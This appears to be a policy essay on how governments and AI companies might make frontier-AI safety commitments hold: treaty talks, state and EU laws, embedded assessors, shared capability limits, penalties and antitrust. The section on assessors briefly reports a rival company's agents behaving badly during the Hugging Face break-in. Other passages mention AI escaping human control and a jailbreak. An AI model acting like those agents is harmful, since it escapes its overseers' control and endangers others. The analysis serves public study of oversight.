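The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has a rough definition of these weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The definition is provisional because the experts agreed that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". They also agreed that the text did not prejudge what kind of instrument it might become.

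By the autumn of 2026, the main dispute was over a binding protocol on AI weapons. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate one and finish a draft in 2027. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable of fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The United States voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but joined Russia in voting against one in 2025.

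The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late. Its members told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. They had dropped the most important word in Schialer's draft, "protocol", which would have made the instrument a treaty. The UN disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

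Many states support such rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a smaller figure, and according to Jurist even that included states merely open to negotiating. But the members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. Even if each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Here the objectors are already known, and they include two of the strongest military powers.

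Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva talks and write one without its opponents, as governments did with landmines. That would produce binding law, but the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons would not be party to it. Staying keeps those countries in the negotiations but gives each of them a veto. The talks have not yet produced a rule on autonomous weapons that a state could break.

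### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to try a different forum for frontier AI, the G20 group of large economies. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that nations should agree that humans must always keep control.

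*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves science and medicine and is kept from bad actors.

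As announced, these are aims that don't commit any government to a specific action. If the G20 adopted them word for word, they would fail the Commission's test of clear and specific terms as plainly as the Political Declaration does. Britain's own objection to the Paris statement, that it lacked practical clarity, would also apply to them. The British government may fix this, since its AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The second guardrail would be the easiest to make specific, because it is possible to check whether a government received an incident report by a certain date.

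The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. But the G20 works by consensus, and an American government that rejects global governance of AI is unlikely to accept much more than voluntary principles. China has readily endorsed general statements, as in Paris, so it might well accept a text vague enough for the United States.

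According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. This avoids burdening companies in Britain with rules that their competitors elsewhere don't face, but it also makes British law wait for other governments to agree. If the G20 talks end without agreement, as Geneva's did, Britain could reach 2028 without either an agreement or a law.

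## Designs meant to survive a defection

While Britain waits for an international agreement, California and the European Union already have laws that bind developers whatever their rivals do. Other designs rely on outside assessors, limits that several companies accept together, or penalties that hurt a defector without making anyone else less careful. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, hinders some of these designs.

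### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

A company that ignores a purely voluntary framework faces few legal consequences. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, changes that for the largest developers. According to 404 Media, the law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make their safety protocols public. It also requires them to follow those protocols, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

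Under SB 53, a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act therefore bans secret changes, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from openly dropping its pause commitment. The law has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. However, if a company's framework contains an escape clause, the company can use it without breaking the law when the clause's conditions are met.

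In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California does not appear to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under the law. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a regulator could usefully read safety frameworks the same way, because otherwise companies gain by writing them vaguely.

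Three months later OpenAI published a separate framework for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework. If California treats this as the legally binding framework, a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone may no longer be illegal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's.

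The EU's AI Act places safety duties on every company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk in Europe, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, so a company gains much less by rejecting the code than by staying out of a pledge like Seoul's.

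The code has probably had some effect on which risks companies cover. It requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Three months before the code came out, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, but its 2026 framework for regulators includes harmful manipulation.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

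Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June proposal from OpenAI for "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Congress may be more willing to act once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

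### Assessors inside the companies

Laws and pledges deter cheating only if somebody is likely to notice it. Outside assessors address that problem. In September, Amodei described their job as checking that a company keeps its commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

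An assessor could tell one company whether another is keeping a commitment without revealing the second company's secrets. If OpenAI wanted to know whether Anthropic was keeping its 14-day wait, an assessor could check which research jobs used the new model during those two weeks and answer yes or no, without describing the research. METR works inside both companies, so it could apply the same test to each. Such an exchange would need consent from both, and neither has announced one.

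A clean report reassures a rival more when the assessors can see more. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic is cheating. If the assessors would catch 70% of breaches and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers OpenAI's estimate to about 7%. If narrow access means they would catch only 30%, the estimate falls only to about 15%. A company that restricts its assessors therefore makes it harder to show that it is keeping its commitments.

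The evidence so far comes mostly from incidents that were already known. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei relied on it when he described how a rival's agents had behaved. One company thus learned from an outsider what had happened inside another. But the break-in was already public, so it is weak evidence of whether assessors would find something a company was trying to hide.

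Amodei compared the assessors to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine a company or stop a training run. In a stag hunt, where each company would hold back if it knew the others were doing so, a report might be enough. But a company determined to win the race could put up with the bad publicity or end the assessors' access.

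### Shared limits on capability

A company that stops alone can't be sure that anyone else will stop. Signatories of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. On 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted more than 1,200 two days later. The AI Daily Brief notes that they signed as individual employees, not for their companies.

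The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It set no limit, so no company can defect from it. Any method of detecting defectors would have to come from the tools it asked for. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when AIs above a chosen capability level appear in a given country or worldwide, and suggests it may be sensible to start with domestic regulation.

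Amodei's November essay turned much of his September call for shared standards and slower progress into a proposed law for companies at or near the frontier (summarised by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release, and embedded assessors would monitor the companies. Capability thresholds would stop any model whose safety had not kept pace with its abilities. A defector would probably be discovered by the assessors or testers and ordered to stop. Of the three proposals, only this one has a consequence that a defector can't ignore, but Congress would have to pass it.

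The law would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days on its own. According to Parekh, Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that waits alone loses about 15% of that lead in 14 days and nearly all of it in 90.

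Häggström thinks a company should accept that loss. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models before humans lose control, so 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. He favours stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that however its rivals behave. Anthropic answers, as quoted by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that stopping alone isn't quite so futile, but they were short.

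OpenAI proposes a shared ceiling that moves. On 22 November Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits and suggested perplexity as a common measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. If a model on average gives the correct fragment a probability p (strictly, the geometric mean), its perplexity is 1/p, and its loss is the logarithm of that:

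loss = ln(1/p)

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, where a lower loss means better prediction, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next fragment of code a probability of about 37%, and the later models gave it about 47%.

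On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies should pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

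Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses and explaining why they are a poor basis for a limit. Each company tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company isn't equivalent to 0.8 at another. Assessors could fix this by testing every company's model on the same secret text.

Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, but companies then improve it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Without defecting, a company could comply with a perplexity limit and put the computing it saved into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path".

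| Proposal | Who would notice a defector | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Nothing, since it sets no limit |
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | METR's assessors | A public report |
| Amodei's proposed law | Assessors and licensed testers | The government could block training or release |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Each company, from its own scores | Altman and Brockman did not say |

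Alaga and Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other companies, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper gives four versions of the scheme. If one company kept going, the others could call for a boycott where the pause rests on public pressure, sue where it rests on an agreement among the companies, leave the matter to the auditor where it rests on contracts with a single auditor, or report the company to a regulator where it rests on law.

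### Penalties that leave other safeguards alone

All of these proposals let the careful companies keep their own safeguards when one company defects. Fehr and Gächter's experiments suggest that this matters, since people cooperated much more when they could punish a free rider without contributing less themselves. Five such penalties are available against an AI company, though there is little evidence for each.

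A defector could lose customers and staff. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on this, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that applicants sometimes praise Anthropic's practices to get a job there, which would mislead rivals about how much those practices matter. He also thinks the standards at the top are still far too low. Staff may have more influence than customers because skilled researchers are scarce and can see what happens inside. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

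Large buyers could refuse to do business with a company that breaks its framework. A government is the most powerful buyer, but it may want less restraint. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use and gave work to competitors.

Suppliers could hurt a defector quickly by cutting off its computing power, because few companies make advanced chips or run the largest data centres. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out much of that computing, also compete with the leading developers or invest in them. A joint refusal to supply a rival could be an illegal boycott, and a defector refused by only one supplier might switch to another.

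Insurers could charge a careless company more. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, covering that risk costs about $1 million a year before the insurer's expenses. If relaxed safeguards raise the chance to 1%, the cost rises to $10 million. This works only if the insurer can have the safeguards inspected, which assessors could do, and if the company is liable for the harm. Amodei argues that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz agrees. Insurance works badly for the worst cases, because no insurer could pay for a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company that expects such a disaster to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to insure against it.

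Governments can act much faster than insurers. On a Friday in June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed approval before offering its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken both models offline by ten that evening. No competitor had to lower its safeguards, but Anthropic had broken no pledge. It said the government had acted over a narrow potential jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and that the same standard would essentially halt every company's new releases. Such power helps commitments survive only if the government uses it against companies that break them.

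### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few types, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead, a competition lawyer, warns that a court might treat a joint pause the same way.

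Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers.

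The antitrust risk varies with the version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal agreement among competitors is the riskiest version, while separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend. A legal duty to pause would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Verification, notification and penalties for defectors make a pause more likely to last, but they also help prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

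On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. The complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

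According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety, so both sides claim to be protecting the public.

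The weakest part of the case is probably the agreement. Saying publicly that an industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it, and the executives set no speed or date. Evidence from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, supports the claim that they coordinated. He confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Even a weak antitrust suit can deter companies from agreeing to slow down. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $10 each. Triple damages would come to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one breach of a safety framework. A cautious lawyer would worry more about the company's agreements with rivals than about whether it complied with its own framework.

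Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust policy needs to change. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may prevent useful cooperation, and calls for official guidance on which kinds are legally safe. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most experts in *AI & Antitrust*, a US Chamber of Commerce survey published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would help less against suits by subscribers or state attorneys general, since it doesn't bind them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption.

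### Incumbents, foreign rivals and open models

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* accepts that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A ceiling that nobody may pass would keep rivals from overtaking the leader.

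Amodei replied, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of spending. A ceiling on capability also lets smaller firms catch up with the leader, even if it stops them from overtaking it. This answers much of the objection to safety rules in general, but less of the objection to private agreements. Compliance costs also take up a larger share of smaller firms' revenue once they pass the threshold. A cost of $10 million a year is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. Limits set by a legislature, with a waiver that covers only safety and expires unless renewed, would be harder to use as cover for collusion than limits the leading companies choose themselves.

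A scheme that covers only American companies leaves out Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If a nine-month lead shrank by the full length of every wait, it would be gone after three generations of models with 90-day waits, or about 19 with 14-day waits. This calculation is pessimistic because the wait applies only to using a new model for AI research, and because Chinese companies that learn from American releases would also slow down somewhat.

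Amodei and Mowshowitz both argue that the United States can slow Chinese developers in other ways, chiefly through tighter controls on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Export controls impose a penalty without requiring anyone to lower a safeguard, but they also make China less likely to join a shared limit, because it sees them as an attempt to hold it back. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

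Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have to apply before release, because neither the developer nor a government can recall copies once they have spread. By contrast, a developer can withdraw a hosted model that breaks a shared limit, as Anthropic did within hours in June. European law can reach a foreign developer that offers its model in Europe, and any government can regulate the cloud companies that host foreign models on its territory, but neither measure can stop a person abroad from running a downloaded copy. Shared limits would still reduce the risk from the strongest models, which the participating companies build, and would give everyone else more time to prepare before similar abilities appear in open models.
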